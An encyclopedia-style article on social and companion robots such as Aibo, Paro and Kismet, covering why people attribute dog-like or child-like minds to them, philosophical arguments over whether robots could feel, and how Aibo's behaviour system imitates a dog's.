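# Dog-like and child-like minds in social robots: whether robots could have them and why people attribute them

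## Social robots and the comparison with dogs and children

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people by following social cues and norms. It may turn its head towards whoever is talking or respond to a stroke on the back. A companion robot is a social robot whose main purpose is company, play or comfort. Many look like pets or small children, and people who own, sell or write about them often describe them as if they also had the mind of a dog or a child. Philosophers and engineers have asked whether a machine could have such a mind. Psychologists have mostly asked what people believe when they talk this way and what leads them to do so.

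Researchers have no agreed definition of "robot". *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023) sets out the usual working definition, which is a machine that has a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators (such as motors) that let it respond in order to perform some task. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, since it detects a chair leg and steers round it. It is not a social robot, though, because it isn't designed to deal with people as people. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020) reserves the term "social robot" for robots that show social behaviour and follow norms when they communicate, which they can do without having a human shape.

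### The robots

The best-known robot dog is Sony's Aibo, which went on sale in 1999, later went off the market, and returned in a new version in 2018. In June 2026, Sony announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stocks ran out, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) reported that by late November the robot had sold out, production had ended, and Sony was repairing Aibos that owners had given up and placing them in hospitals.

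Jennie is a newer robot dog from the American company Tombot, meant for people who cannot look after a live animal, many of whom have dementia. It is shaped like a Labrador puppy lying down. Dezeen (2025) reported that it has touch sensors under its coat and barks in response to voice commands. Tombot had more than 23,000 pre-orders and waiting-list entries in June 2026 but had not yet delivered any dogs, according to The Next Web's *Tombot raises $7m to bring its robotic dog Jennie to market* (2026). The company planned its first deliveries for that autumn.

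Paro is a robot in the form of a baby harp seal. Its inventor, the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata, wanted it to do the work of a therapy animal in places that cannot take live ones, according to Highlighting Japan's *An Appealing Therapeutic Robot for Eldercare* (2014). It went on sale in Japan in 2005, and JAXA's *PARO for Emotional Support* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a medical device in 2009. Shibata chose a baby seal because hardly anyone knows how one moves. He told Nagoya University that a robot cat would disappoint people, because everyone knows how a cat moves and no engineer can reproduce it.

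Three other robots have human features. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began work on Kismet, a robotic head, in 1997. *MIT team building social robot* (MIT News, 2001) explained that its big blue eyes, lips, ears and eyebrows copied features that draw care from adults. MIT's project page compares its exchanges with people to those between a parent and an infant. Robovie, presented at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto (Ishiguro, Ono and colleagues, 2001, *Robovie*), has a humanlike torso on a wheeled base. *Robots taking human form*, a news item of the time, reported that when people stroked its head, it hugged them and softly said "I love you". Nao is a small walking humanoid that researchers and teachers use widely. The French company Aldebaran developed it, and Maxtronics has continued it since 2025.

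### Three meanings of a dog-like or child-like mind

Someone who credits a robot with a dog-like mind may be making any of three claims:

- **Resemblance:** the robot looks or behaves like a dog.
- **Attribution:** people judge the robot to have a dog's mind.
- **Capacity:** the robot has the mental capacities of a dog.

Saying that a robot has a "dog-like" or "child-like" mind can mean that it resembles a dog or child, that people attribute such a mind to it, or that it has some of the same mental capacities. A mental capacity is something a mind can do or undergo, such as remembering, planning, wanting or feeling pain. Each claim needs different evidence. Comparing a film of the robot with a film of a puppy goes a long way towards settling whether the two are alike. To study attribution, researchers have to question and watch people. To find out whether a robot has a mental capacity, they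 have to test the robot itself and explain what the tests could establish, which is hard to do for feelings.

Suppose a woman comes home and her robot dog walks to the door, barks and wags its tail. Aibo can do something close to this. According to ABC News, it remembers its owner's face, waddles towards people and "acts happy when petted". Judged only by resemblance, the greeting succeeds, since a puppy does much the same.

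A robot greets a woman, who says, "She missed me." Her brother, who saw the same greeting, says that the robot's camera has matched her face. The robot's behaviour alone therefore does not determine what people attribute to it.

A dog that misses someone remembers that particular person, notices that the person is gone and feels worse for it. Software that can match a stored face to a new image gives a robot part of that memory, but nothing that obviously amounts to feeling worse. A robot could therefore have some of the capacities behind a dog's greeting but lack the one its owner cares about most.

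There are other cases in which one of these claims is true and another is false. If the robot's leg motors fail, it no longer comes to the door, but it can still match her face as well as before. A real dog that sleeps through her return still has all its capacities. And a child can call a teddy bear sad, to take Nyholm's example, although the bear does nothing.

Yoshiyuki Katsuno, who runs Sony's programme for rehoming Aibos, told ABC News that owners who part with one feel they are sending off something like "their own child". This is strong evidence that owners are attached to their Aibos, but weaker evidence that they think Aibo has a child's mind, or any mind, since people also grow attached to cars and wedding rings.

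Prescott and Robillard draw a related distinction between what robots are and how people see them, and they trace much of the ethical debate about social robots to it. Roboticists have sometimes needed to consider only how people see robots. In *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, Breazeal and Scassellati wrote that a robot must convey intentionality "in order to interact socially with a human", by which they meant that the human must believe the robot has beliefs, desires and intentions. A robot could meet this condition without having any beliefs or desires of its own. MIT News was careful about this distinction in 2001, when it wrote of Kismet's "emotion-like processes" and put the word "emotions" in quotation marks.

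### Terms for the attribution of minds

Mind attribution means judging or saying that something has mental capacities, or acting as if it does, whether or not it has them. People's judgments, words and actions usually agree, but they can differ. An owner might say that her robot missed her and still feel no unease about leaving it switched off for a month.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. It includes seeing faces in random patterns as well as attributing minds. People also read social meaning into the movements of simple geometric shapes, as the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. The term fits robot dogs imperfectly, since an owner who treats Aibo as a puppy attributes a dog's characteristics to it more than a person's. Nyholm describes an older tradition that treats anthropomorphism as a bias or a category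 mistake, and a newer one among social roboticists, who regard it as a tool for making robots easier to deal with.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance as a way to predict what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and assuming it acts sensibly on them. He contrasted it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of nature, and the design stance, which relies on what the thing is for. A person can use all three to predict what the robot at the door will do. It will fall if someone tips it too far (physical), a matched face will set off its approach routine (design), and it will follow its owner into the kitchen because it wants to be with her (intentional). The last prediction may well come true, and a person can make it without having a view on whether the robot feels anything. Prescott and Robillard mention a later addition to Dennett's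 list, the phenomenal stance, in which a person sees the thing as capable of awareness or as a moral agent.

A 2007 survey of how people perceive minds introduced the terms agency and experience as a pair. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel, for example pain, pleasure or fear. A robot that came to the door on purpose would have agency, and if it was glad, it would also have experience. Surveys of this kind record people's ratings, so a high score for experience means that people think a thing can feel.

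Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Most people use it without noticing. It matters to robots because people draw on it when they attribute a mind to a robot, and because a robot with a child-like mind might need it too. Psychologists often probe it with a false-belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another can believe something untrue. In a common version, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. A second doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of where the first doll believes it is.

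### What dogs can do and feel

Claims about dog-like minds in robots need to be checked against what real dogs can do. The most studied ability is following a pointing hand to hidden food. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested hunting dogs with their owners in Germany, Madagascar, Mongolia, Peru and Vanuatu, with at least 30 pairs in each place. Dogs in Germany, Madagascar and Mongolia chose the right container between 67 and 76 percent of the time, clearly above chance. Dogs in Vanuatu and Peru did not reliably do better than chance, though only eight Peruvian dogs completed valid trials.

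It is less clear how dogs understand the gesture. For *ManyDogs 1* (2023), the ManyDogs Project, a network of laboratories, tested 455 dogs at 20 sites on a two-cup pointing task. In one condition the experimenter made eye contact and said the dog's name before pointing; in the other the experimenter looked down and cleared their throat. If dogs take pointing as a message addressed to them, the eye contact and name should help. Dogs chose the indicated cup more often than chance in both conditions, with no detectable difference between them, and the project acknowledged in *ManyDogs Newsletter 1* (2024) that dogs had followed the points only weakly with this method. The review *In what sense are dogs special?* distinguishes using another animal's behaviour as a cue from understanding what that animal has in mind, and pointing tasks establish only the first. Dogs are not the only animals with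 this skill, as *Goats Follow Human Pointing Gestures in an Object Choice Task* shows.

Bräuer and colleagues also found that dogs look to a person when they meet a strange and possibly dangerous object, and when a problem turns out to have no solution. Researchers still dispute whether a dog facing an unsolvable problem is asking for help or has given up on the box. In another test, owners forbade their dogs to take some food and then kept their eyes either open or shut. The dogs took it about as often in both cases, although previous studies had found that dogs hold back when a person can see them. Bräuer and colleagues suspect that their result differed because owners gave the order less consistently than a trained experimenter would have. Inferring a capacity from behaviour therefore requires care even with live dogs.

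Dogs form attachments, which are lasting bonds to particular individuals whose presence calms them and whose absence distresses them. The evidence for emotions is less direct. Researchers generally accept that dogs have basic emotions such as fear and pleasure, but infer this from behaviour and from bodily processes that dogs share with other mammals. For example, friendly contact raises oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in both dog and owner. Guilt and shame are much more doubtful, because they seem to require some idea of how one appears to others.

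For *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*, Neldner, Maurits and colleagues interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults. Participants generally agreed that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals think as humans do. Their answers varied more between societies on whether animals feel as humans do. A person who says a robot has a dog's mind may therefore mean that it has feelings but only a modest sort of thinking.

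### What children can do at different ages

"Child-like" is vaguer than "dog-like" because a child's abilities change so quickly. At about one year, most infants follow a pointing finger and point at things themselves, often just to share an interest. They check a parent's face before approaching something strange, protest when the parent leaves and may say a few words. Dogs show many of the same behaviors. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, a study of puppies six to seven weeks old, cites earlier comparisons in which the social skills of dogs and human infants had a similar structure that chimpanzees and bonobos did not share.

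By age two, children's development has diverged from that of dogs. Most two-year-olds put two words together, recognise themselves in a mirror and have begun to pretend, for example by feeding a doll from an empty spoon. Four-year-olds talk in full sentences about things that happened last week, and around this age many start to pass false-belief tests. By six, many children can also work out what one person thinks another believes, hide disappointment to be polite and keep to the rules of a game. These ages are averages. Neldner and colleagues place the development of theory of mind between four and seven, and note that test results differ between communities, perhaps because some cultures place little importance on guessing what others think.

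Children usually understand more than they can say, but robots need not acquire abilities in the same order. Prescott and Robillard wrote that a social robot of 2020 could appear to talk like an adult yet understand less of the situation around it than a two-year-old. No single age describes such a robot, so a comparison with a child has to name the ability as well as the age.

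## Philosophical arguments about whether a robot could have a dog's or a child's mind

Hardly anyone who argues about robot minds thinks today's robots feel anything, but people disagree about what would have to change before one could. Some philosophers and roboticists think the right kind of internal processing would be enough, whatever the machine is made of. Others think feeling depends on a living body, or something very close to one.

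Whether a robot could feel is a harder question than whether it could think or perceive. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, doubt that butterflies have visual experiences, even though butterflies can see and can recognise a colour under changing light. In the same way, a robot dog might see its owner at the door and experience nothing. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious, and many writers call it sentient, if there is something it is like to be that being. Anything that can feel pain meets this condition.

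### Winfield's argument from self-models

In *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* (Robohub, 2014), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, explained why he had come to doubt the distinction between a robot that behaves as if it has feelings and one that really has them. He used to think that the first was easy to make and the second was quite another matter.

Part of Winfield's doubt was about what "really" having a feeling means. He rejects the common contrast between feelings as messy chemistry and thinking as something clean, like computing, because damage to the brain's emotional centre can leave a person unable to make decisions. He also distrusts the idea that only living things can feel, because people who hold it don't apply it to all living things. They think a single cell is too simple, might allow a crocodile hunger but not regret, and allow dogs a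 rich range of emotions. When asked how they know about dogs, they point to behaviour and say the dog acts pleased because it is pleased. They can add that dogs share much of our body chemistry.

Winfield then argued that an artificial thing can imitate a natural property and also have it. Roboticists who call a robot intelligent usually mean that it behaves as if it were, which makes its intelligence sound like mere imitation. But aircraft and flapping-wing robots also imitate birds in some sense, the robots more closely, and it would be absurd to say that they aren't really flying. Winfield had once made an exception for feelings, but he dropped it in 2014.

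He proposed that a robot would get feelings from a self-model, a simulation of the robot that runs inside it and lets it work out how an action would affect it. He did not think that programming a robot to act happy would give it feelings, and he saw no need to copy hormones. Programming a self-model is an engineering problem, and Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska's *Understanding the sense of self through robotics* describes an emerging view that networks of predictive models can produce key parts of a sense of self in robots.

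When the owner of a robot dog with such a model reaches for the off switch, the robot can predict that its game will end, and perhaps that the game would have continued if it had stayed out of reach. Winfield thinks this could amount to something like regret. If the robot also models how actions affect other robots and people, it has an artificial theory of mind, which he regards as a precondition for empathy. He concludes that its choices would then show regret, guilt, pleasure or even love so authentically that nobody could claim it lacked feelings.

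The comparison with flight supports a weaker conclusion. It shows that imitating something does not rule out doing it, but whether imitation is enough depends on the property. Anything that holds itself up in the air and travels through it is flying, and an observer can check this. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, by the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), notes that a chess program does, in a sense, play chess, but a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. The dispute is over whether pleasure is more like chess or more like rain. McLaughlin and Rose also use the comparison with flight, but more cautiously. They argue that because the first aeroplane showed that a flying thing need not be alive, nobody should assume from the outset that a feeling thing must be.

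The step from a self-model to feelings is harder to defend, because a system could predict a bad outcome without minding it. A chess program can predict the loss of its queen and choose another move, but few people suppose that it dreads the loss. Self-modelling also seems unnecessary for the simplest feelings, since newborn babies feel pain and hunger but probably don't work out how various actions would affect them. Even if observers could find no argument against Winfield's robot having feelings, it might still have none.

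Winfield added a postscript after a colleague objected that he had confused feeling with emotion, and that his design might produce artificial empathy but not artificial emotion. He admitted the confusion, explaining that he had used "feelings" in the everyday sense and wasn't sure he understood emotions well enough to argue. His main interest was "artificial subjectivity", and he argued that a robot that had it and expressed it in its behaviour could surely be said to behave emotionally. That may be so, but it assumes the robot has subjective experience, which the self-model was supposed to explain. His argument still holds for agency, since a robot with a good model of itself and of others could foresee how its actions would affect others and choose accordingly, as a considerate dog or child does.

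### Whether feeling needs a living body

Winfield set body chemistry aside, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think that feeling starts in the body. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) contrasts robots, which usually pursue goals that people gave them, with living things, which have their own goal of staying alive. Living things do this through homeostasis, the regulation of conditions such as temperature and chemical balance within the limits that life allows. In creatures that have minds, they write, feelings are the mental expression of how this regulation is going. Hunger and pain, for example, alert an animal to something that needs attention and guide what it does next.

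On this account, present robots lack feelings partly because people keep them charged, cool and intact, so they have little to lose. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio would change that by building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the skin could threaten what lies underneath. The robot would detect the damage and start a repair. Its neural networks would also connect its internal condition with its surroundings, so that it could learn which situations put it at risk. Man and Damasio write of "equivalents" to feeling, and say only that such machines might acquire a motivation akin to the one that feelings provide.

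Self-regulation alone is an easy standard for machines to meet. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), which applies Damasio's ideas to existing machines, counts a Roomba's return to its charging station as a way of restoring homeostasis. A refrigerator also keeps its internal temperature within a narrow range. If neither machine feels anything, anyone who argues from homeostasis has to explain what else living bodies do to produce feeling.

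Seth starts from the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong, and that what we perceive is its best guess about what causes those signals. On this theory, the brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but mainly to keep the body within safe limits. This would explain why emotions feel good or bad, whereas sights mostly present us with objects in space. The regulation extends to single cells, including neurons, which constantly rebuild their own material. A car factory produces cars and a computer produces outputs, but neither produces itself. Because living things do, they have no clear division, like the one between software and hardware, between a process and the material that carries it out.

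Seth concludes that if this is right, a machine could be conscious only if it were also alive in some relevant sense. He doesn't restrict this to carbon-based life, and he doesn't think all living things are conscious. He acknowledges that his arguments against the rival view make it less plausible without disproving it, and that researchers still dispute parts of the theory he relies on.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies a stricter test. It argues that hunger not only causes an animal to look for food but also matters to the animal's body. A machine that could anticipate events would still depend on outsiders to build and maintain the system it used to anticipate them. Winfield's robot would fail this test however good its self-model was. A puppy passes, even though people feed it and take it to the vet, because its own cells turn the food into body tissue. No robot dog does anything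 similar with a battery charge.

The main opponents of this view are functionalists, who hold that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes the computational version of this theory, which treats the mind as software running on the brain's hardware and holds that consciousness arises wherever the right computations occur. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the functionalist's answer to the argument from living bodies, which is that metabolism and self-maintenance are features of our own consciousness but not of consciousness in general. Every feeling creature we know of keeps itself alive, but these creatures share many other features too, and it is hard to tell which ones matter.

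Functionalists also argue for their view with a thought experiment, which *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes in order to dispute. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip that does exactly the same job. The change is so small that the person's experience surely stays the same. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. If no single replacement changed the person's experience, the silicon brain is conscious too.

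One weakness of the argument is its assumption that a chip could do "exactly the same job" as a neuron. Seth mentions evidence that neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals to clear, so it would either leave out something the neuron does or have to imitate the neuron's upkeep as well as its signals. Small changes can also add up, so replacing many neurons could matter even if replacing one does not. And even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a machine with the detailed organisation of a brain. A robot dog that matches faces and runs a greeting routine is nothing like a silicon copy of a dog's brain, so a functionalist can consistently believe that a robot could feel and that no robot dog on sale comes close to doing so.

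Two replies further challenge the appeal to life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung argues that the laws of nature allow conscious machines, including ordinary silicon-based ones. He reasons that we should believe what an ideal science would eventually conclude, and that such a science would attribute consciousness to some possible AI systems. The second premise is a forecast about science, and someone who shares Seth's view will expect a different outcome.

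The argument from living bodies explains much about a dog's feelings, such as why it gets hungry and why injuries hurt. But to rule out the possibility that robots can feel, its defenders would have to identify something that living bodies do, show that feeling is impossible without it, and show that no machine could do it. So far they have made the first step plausible but have not settled the other two.

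### Turing's child machine and Proudfoot's warning

All these proposals specify what the finished robot would have to contain. The mathematician Alan Turing was more interested in how a machine might acquire a mind. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that imitates an adult mind, even if they discarded none of their work, and he wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult's mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

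Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, and would therefore be fairly easy to program. Teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Nobody could expect to get the child program right on the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster.

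Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. He defined a punishment signal as one that makes the machine unlikely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal as one that makes repetition more likely. He noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings" in the machine. He thought rewards and punishments could only ever be part of an education, because a child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. The machine would therefore also need an "unemotional" channel through which its teacher could give it instructions in some language.

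Turing tried this out by hand on a simple design he called a P-type machine. *Child machines*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2017), describes how a "pain" signal cancelled provisional lines of the machine's program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. The machine learned very slowly, and Turing did not consider the experiment a real success. He wanted the machine eventually to acquire initiative as well as discipline by trying out new combinations of the routines it had learned, at which point it would have grown up. For Turing, "child" described a starting point and a way of learning that would lead to an adult intellect, and he wasn't proposing to build a machine that felt like a child.

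Proudfoot traces developmental robotics back to this proposal. The field aims to build robots that acquire abilities in stages through interaction, as infants do. She warns that people, including researchers, readily see such robots as more childlike than they are. Her main example is Kismet, the MIT robot head, whose face could form a shape that people read as a smile. She puts "smile" in quotation marks when she means only the shape. A patient who bares her teeth for the dentist makes the shape without smiling, and a chimpanzee's bared-teeth display looks much like a human smile but has a different meaning.

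According to Proudfoot, a facial shape is a smile because of the rest of the smiler's behaviour. People smile at friends more than at enemies, and what they do next shows whether a smile is welcoming, cynical or flirtatious. A contented smile goes with settling into a chair and sighing after a job is done. The robot Kismet did none of this, and its expressions moved stiffly from one to the next, so she concludes that it did not smile, although people smiled back at it.

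Proudfoot's own account of infancy raises a complication. Babies at first smile without meaning anything by it. Adults take the smile as a sign of happiness and smile back, and through many such exchanges the baby learns to smile at people. Parents therefore also attribute more to the baby than is there, and this helps the baby learn. Developmental roboticists hope that robots can learn in a similar way. Researchers working on Diego-san, a robot toddler, found that four-month-old infants time their smiles to make their mothers smile as much as possible while smiling as little as possible themselves. They programmed the same timing into the robot, and people responded to it as mothers do to infants. But the robot had not learned the timing itself. Treating a machine as if it meant its smile can help teach it only if the machine can learn from being treated that way.

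Proudfoot sees no reason to believe that machines will never smile, but she thinks the announcements that they already do have come too early. She judges by behaviour, however, and Kismet fails her standard because it does too little, in too few situations. She leaves open what to say about a robot that did everything a baby does.

### What perfect imitation would show

McLaughlin and Rose examine a view they call nomological behaviourism, which holds that, as a law of nature, two beings disposed to behave outwardly in exactly the same ways also have the same conscious experiences. They suspect that something like this view explains roboticists' confidence that sentient machines are coming.

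McLaughlin and Rose point out that if the behaviourist's law were true, anyone who wanted to build a sentient robot should copy a newborn baby or a koala rather than an adult human, whose conversation is far too complicated to reproduce. Babies and koalas don't do very much, so engineers may not be far from building a robot that behaves exactly like one of them. Under the law, such a robot baby would feel pain just as a real baby does, and destroying it would be a grave wrong. McLaughlin and Rose think this is plainly false. They say the robot baby would feel nothing, so the law has an exception and fails.

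A behaviourist will answer that this simply denies the view, and McLaughlin and Rose concede that they don't offer the theory of consciousness needed to settle the matter. Their position is more open than their verdict on the robot baby suggests. They don't think that being manufactured rules out having a mind. If scientists assembled a human egg and sperm from basic molecules, the resulting child would be as much a person as any other. They don't think that being a machine rules it out either. They leave open whether something made from silicon and steel could feel, but think behaviour alone cannot settle the question.

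They also tested whether ordinary people share the behaviourist's view. Participants read about a fictional Japanese company that makes robot babies from silicon and steel for teenagers to practise on. In the story, the robots look and behave so much like real babies that nobody can tell the difference, even after looking after one for a whole day. Participants then read that a bee stings both Jane, a two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, her robot double, and rated on a six-point scale how far they agreed that each feels pain. Other questions asked about itches, warmth and pressure, and about a koala, a praying mantis and a Venus flytrap, each paired with a robot copy.

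The 81 participants whose answers counted in the first study rated the living things far higher than the robots. A second study, with 170 participants, added a short test of whether people think past the obvious answer to a puzzle. Those who passed tended to be less willing to attribute feelings to the robots. So people did not reject the robots' feelings merely because they answered without thinking.

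This is good evidence that the behaviourist's law is not common sense, but weak evidence that it is false. Participants tended to attribute more feeling to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, and McLaughlin and Rose see no reason to think a plant feels anything. If people mistakenly attribute feeling to the plant because it is alive, they could also be mistaken in attributing less to the robot because it isn't. The story also stressed how different the robots were inside, which may have encouraged participants to treat the difference as important.

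### The gaming problem

Scientists who study animal pain also have to rely on behaviour, especially in animals whose brains are unlike ours. In an essay republished by YFile (2023), York University's news site, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe some of the markers these scientists use. An animal in pain may nurse a wound until it heals. It may give up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus, but only once the stimulus is severe enough. It may also avoid a place where it was hurt and prefer one where it received a painkiller. Each marker is evidence of pain, but not proof. Such evidence helped persuade British lawmakers to recognise octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient.

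Andrews and Birch argue that if a robot rat passed every test a real rat passes, this would not show that it was sentient, because of what they call the gaming problem. A system games a marker of sentience when it uses human data or a human design to reproduce behaviour that people take as a sign of feeling, without the feeling that normally produces it. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For example, researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face shows pain, so that medical students can learn how hard to press. The robot converts the pressure it registers into an expression modelled on a typical human reaction, so the expression is evidence of good design rather than of pain.

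Toy robot dogs work on the same principle. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson describes one called Teksta, which shows its "emotions" with coloured lights around its eyes. After it attempted a flip and fell over, its eyes turned red and it barked harshly. The girl who owned it said it was angry, but "anger" was only the name of this display. Bryson suspected that the robot had registered its landing as a blow, since its makers had not programmed it to remember the flip.

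Animals raise this worry much less. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* notes that any single marker can occur without sentience in an animal too, so researchers look for many different ones. When an octopus shows many of them, the best explanation is that it feels, since it has never learned from human data which behaviour people find convincing. If someone has designed or trained a machine to show all the markers, finding more of them adds little evidence that it feels.

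Bryson observes that people have bred dogs to meet human expectations of how a dog should behave, so a dog's appealing look may exist partly because of its effect on owners. But the case for dogs' feelings does not depend on such looks. Dogs also limp and guard their wounds, as wild animals do when nobody is watching. And the body chemistry dogs share with us, which Winfield mentioned only in passing, is much of the reason to think that the dog in his own example is pleased to see you.

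Andrews and Birch make one exception, for a robot whose engineers have copied an animal's brain neuron by neuron. If the copy showed the markers of pain, they would take the possibility of pain seriously, because the behaviour would come from the same organisation as in the animal. In 2014, researchers made a first attempt to copy the brain of a nematode worm and used the result to control a Lego robot. Companion robots work quite differently, and for them Andrews and Birch want markers that lie deeper than behaviour, in the computations a system performs. They don't think current theories of consciousness can supply these, because the theories rest on evidence from humans, which doesn't show which features are essential to consciousness and which merely accompany it in us. They recommend studying animals such as octopuses, crabs and bees, in which sentience may have evolved separately, and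 looking for features that recur.

Winfield's self-model is the right sort of candidate, since an engineer could check for it in the design without watching the robot act, but nobody has shown that all feeling animals share it. The gaming problem removes a reason to think that a robot feels, without giving a reason to think that it doesn't. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a response to a later paper by Birch, makes the same point about chatbots, which could be conscious even if people attribute consciousness to them by bad reasoning.

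### Whether robots deserve protection as animals do

McLaughlin and Rose hold that moral status depends on mental abilities alone. In their view, a being that can feel is a moral patient, meaning that it can be wronged, and a robot that feels nothing is not. They think the owner of a present-day robot may switch it off or sell it for parts, but that it would be wrong to slap a humanoid robot in front of a child, because of what the child might learn.

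Kate Darling, who studies human–robot interaction at MIT, made a case for legal protection based on such concerns in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2016). She argued that people protect the animals they care about, and that animal cruelty laws have never closely followed what animals can feel. Many Americans, for example, are appalled at the thought of eating horses but content to eat cows. Many people also respond to social robots as if they were alive. Darling drew on Immanuel Kant's claim that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people, and suggested that abusing a lifelike robot might have a similar effect. Society could therefore have reason to forbid such abuse even if the robot feels nothing.

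In *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio objected to comparing robots with animals. They argue that animals can suffer and robots cannot, and that this difference affects Kant's argument as well. A boy who torments a dog is learning to ignore real suffering, but if he kicks a robot dog, there is no suffering to ignore, and he may know that. Johnson and Verdicchio also think the analogy is misleading about responsibility. A dog has a will of its own, which its owner can train but did not create, whereas people design what a robot does and should answer for it.

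Their objection is strongest against the claim that robots are owed protection for their own sake, which Darling did not need. Her argument depends on whether people who mistreat lifelike robots go on to treat animals or other people worse, and philosophers can't determine that by comparing robots with dogs.

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020), John Danaher defended a bolder position, ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot behaves in roughly the same ways as a being with moral status, we should grant the robot that status too. He allows that the capacity to suffer, rather than behaviour itself, may be what ultimately matters. But he argues that we learn about another being's suffering only from its behaviour, so behaviour has to be sufficient evidence. In his view, anyone who accepts such evidence from a dog but not from a robot is applying a double standard.

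The gaming problem is a serious difficulty for this view. Andrews and Birch accept behaviour as evidence in animals but reject it in many machines, because the machine's behaviour has another explanation. Danaher does not think that a robot's origin or its maker's purposes should disqualify it, provided it keeps up the performance. His principle would therefore protect McLaughlin and Rose's robot baby much as the law protects a real one, while McLaughlin and Rose say that destroying it would end no mental life.

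Danaher thinks that his principle's behavioural standard for moral status may not be very high and that robots may soon meet it. If they do, robot makers would have duties to their robots before switching them on, comparable to those of people deciding whether to have a child.

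## How companion robots produce dog-like and child-like behaviour

The designers of several companion robots have published their control systems, so people can often look up why a robot behaves as it does. Many of these designs borrow from ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings. Ethologists explain an animal's behaviour by its internal state as well as by what is in front of it. For example, a hungry dog will stop for a bone, but will run past it if something is chasing the dog (adapted from Breazeal, 1998, *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*).

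### Aibo's catalogue of dog behaviour

Soon after Sony launched Aibo, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked with the company's engineers on a control system modelled on real dogs. Arkin writes in *Moving Up the Food Chain* that one of the main goals of entertainment robotics is to give people "the illusion of life". The team started from biologists' existing ethogram of the domestic dog, a catalogue of everything the species does. Their version had twelve classes of behaviour, including play, investigation, and eating and drinking. These contained more than 140 smaller modules, such as pawing, sniffing another dog and whining for attention.

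The system chooses among these behaviours by giving each one a value, based on how strong the motivation for it is and how well the things in view suit it. Motivation comes from internal variables. One of them, nourishment, falls over time, and hunger rises as it falls. A behaviour usually needs both motivation and suitable surroundings to be chosen, so a hungry Aibo with no food in sight explores instead of eating. The chosen behaviour also suppresses the others, which stops the robot from switching rapidly between two actions. The system first picks a class of behaviour in this way and then an action within it.

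The team first tested Aibo with only eight basic actions, drawn from three of the catalogue's twelve classes. The robot was in a walled pen 120 centimetres square, where a red circle counted as food, a blue one as water and a green one as its master. As its internal variables rose and fell, it switched between actions much as the team had intended. But it got stuck when it was hungry and could see only water. The system selected "eating and drinking" because water was in view, then found no action that suited both the hunger and the water.

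Aibo's emotions worked in a similar way. Arkin describes scales for pleasantness, arousal and confidence. Pleasantness is high while variables such as hunger and thirst stay within set limits. Arousal follows the time of day and rises sharply when something unexpected happens, and confidence depends on how certain the robot's recognition is. Six emotions, including happiness, fear and disgust, are located in the space these scales define, and the robot's position in that space affects what it does next. The team also listed guilt and spite as variables for later versions, though many researchers doubt that real dogs have these emotions.

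Sony's engineers made most of Aibo's movements by hand with an editing tool. They used reinforcement learning, in which rewards make an action more likely, to let each owner shape which behaviours the robot chose. Aibo also "grew up", because its rules for moving from one behaviour to another changed over time. A puppy's behaviour also changes with age, but its body and brain develop at the same time.

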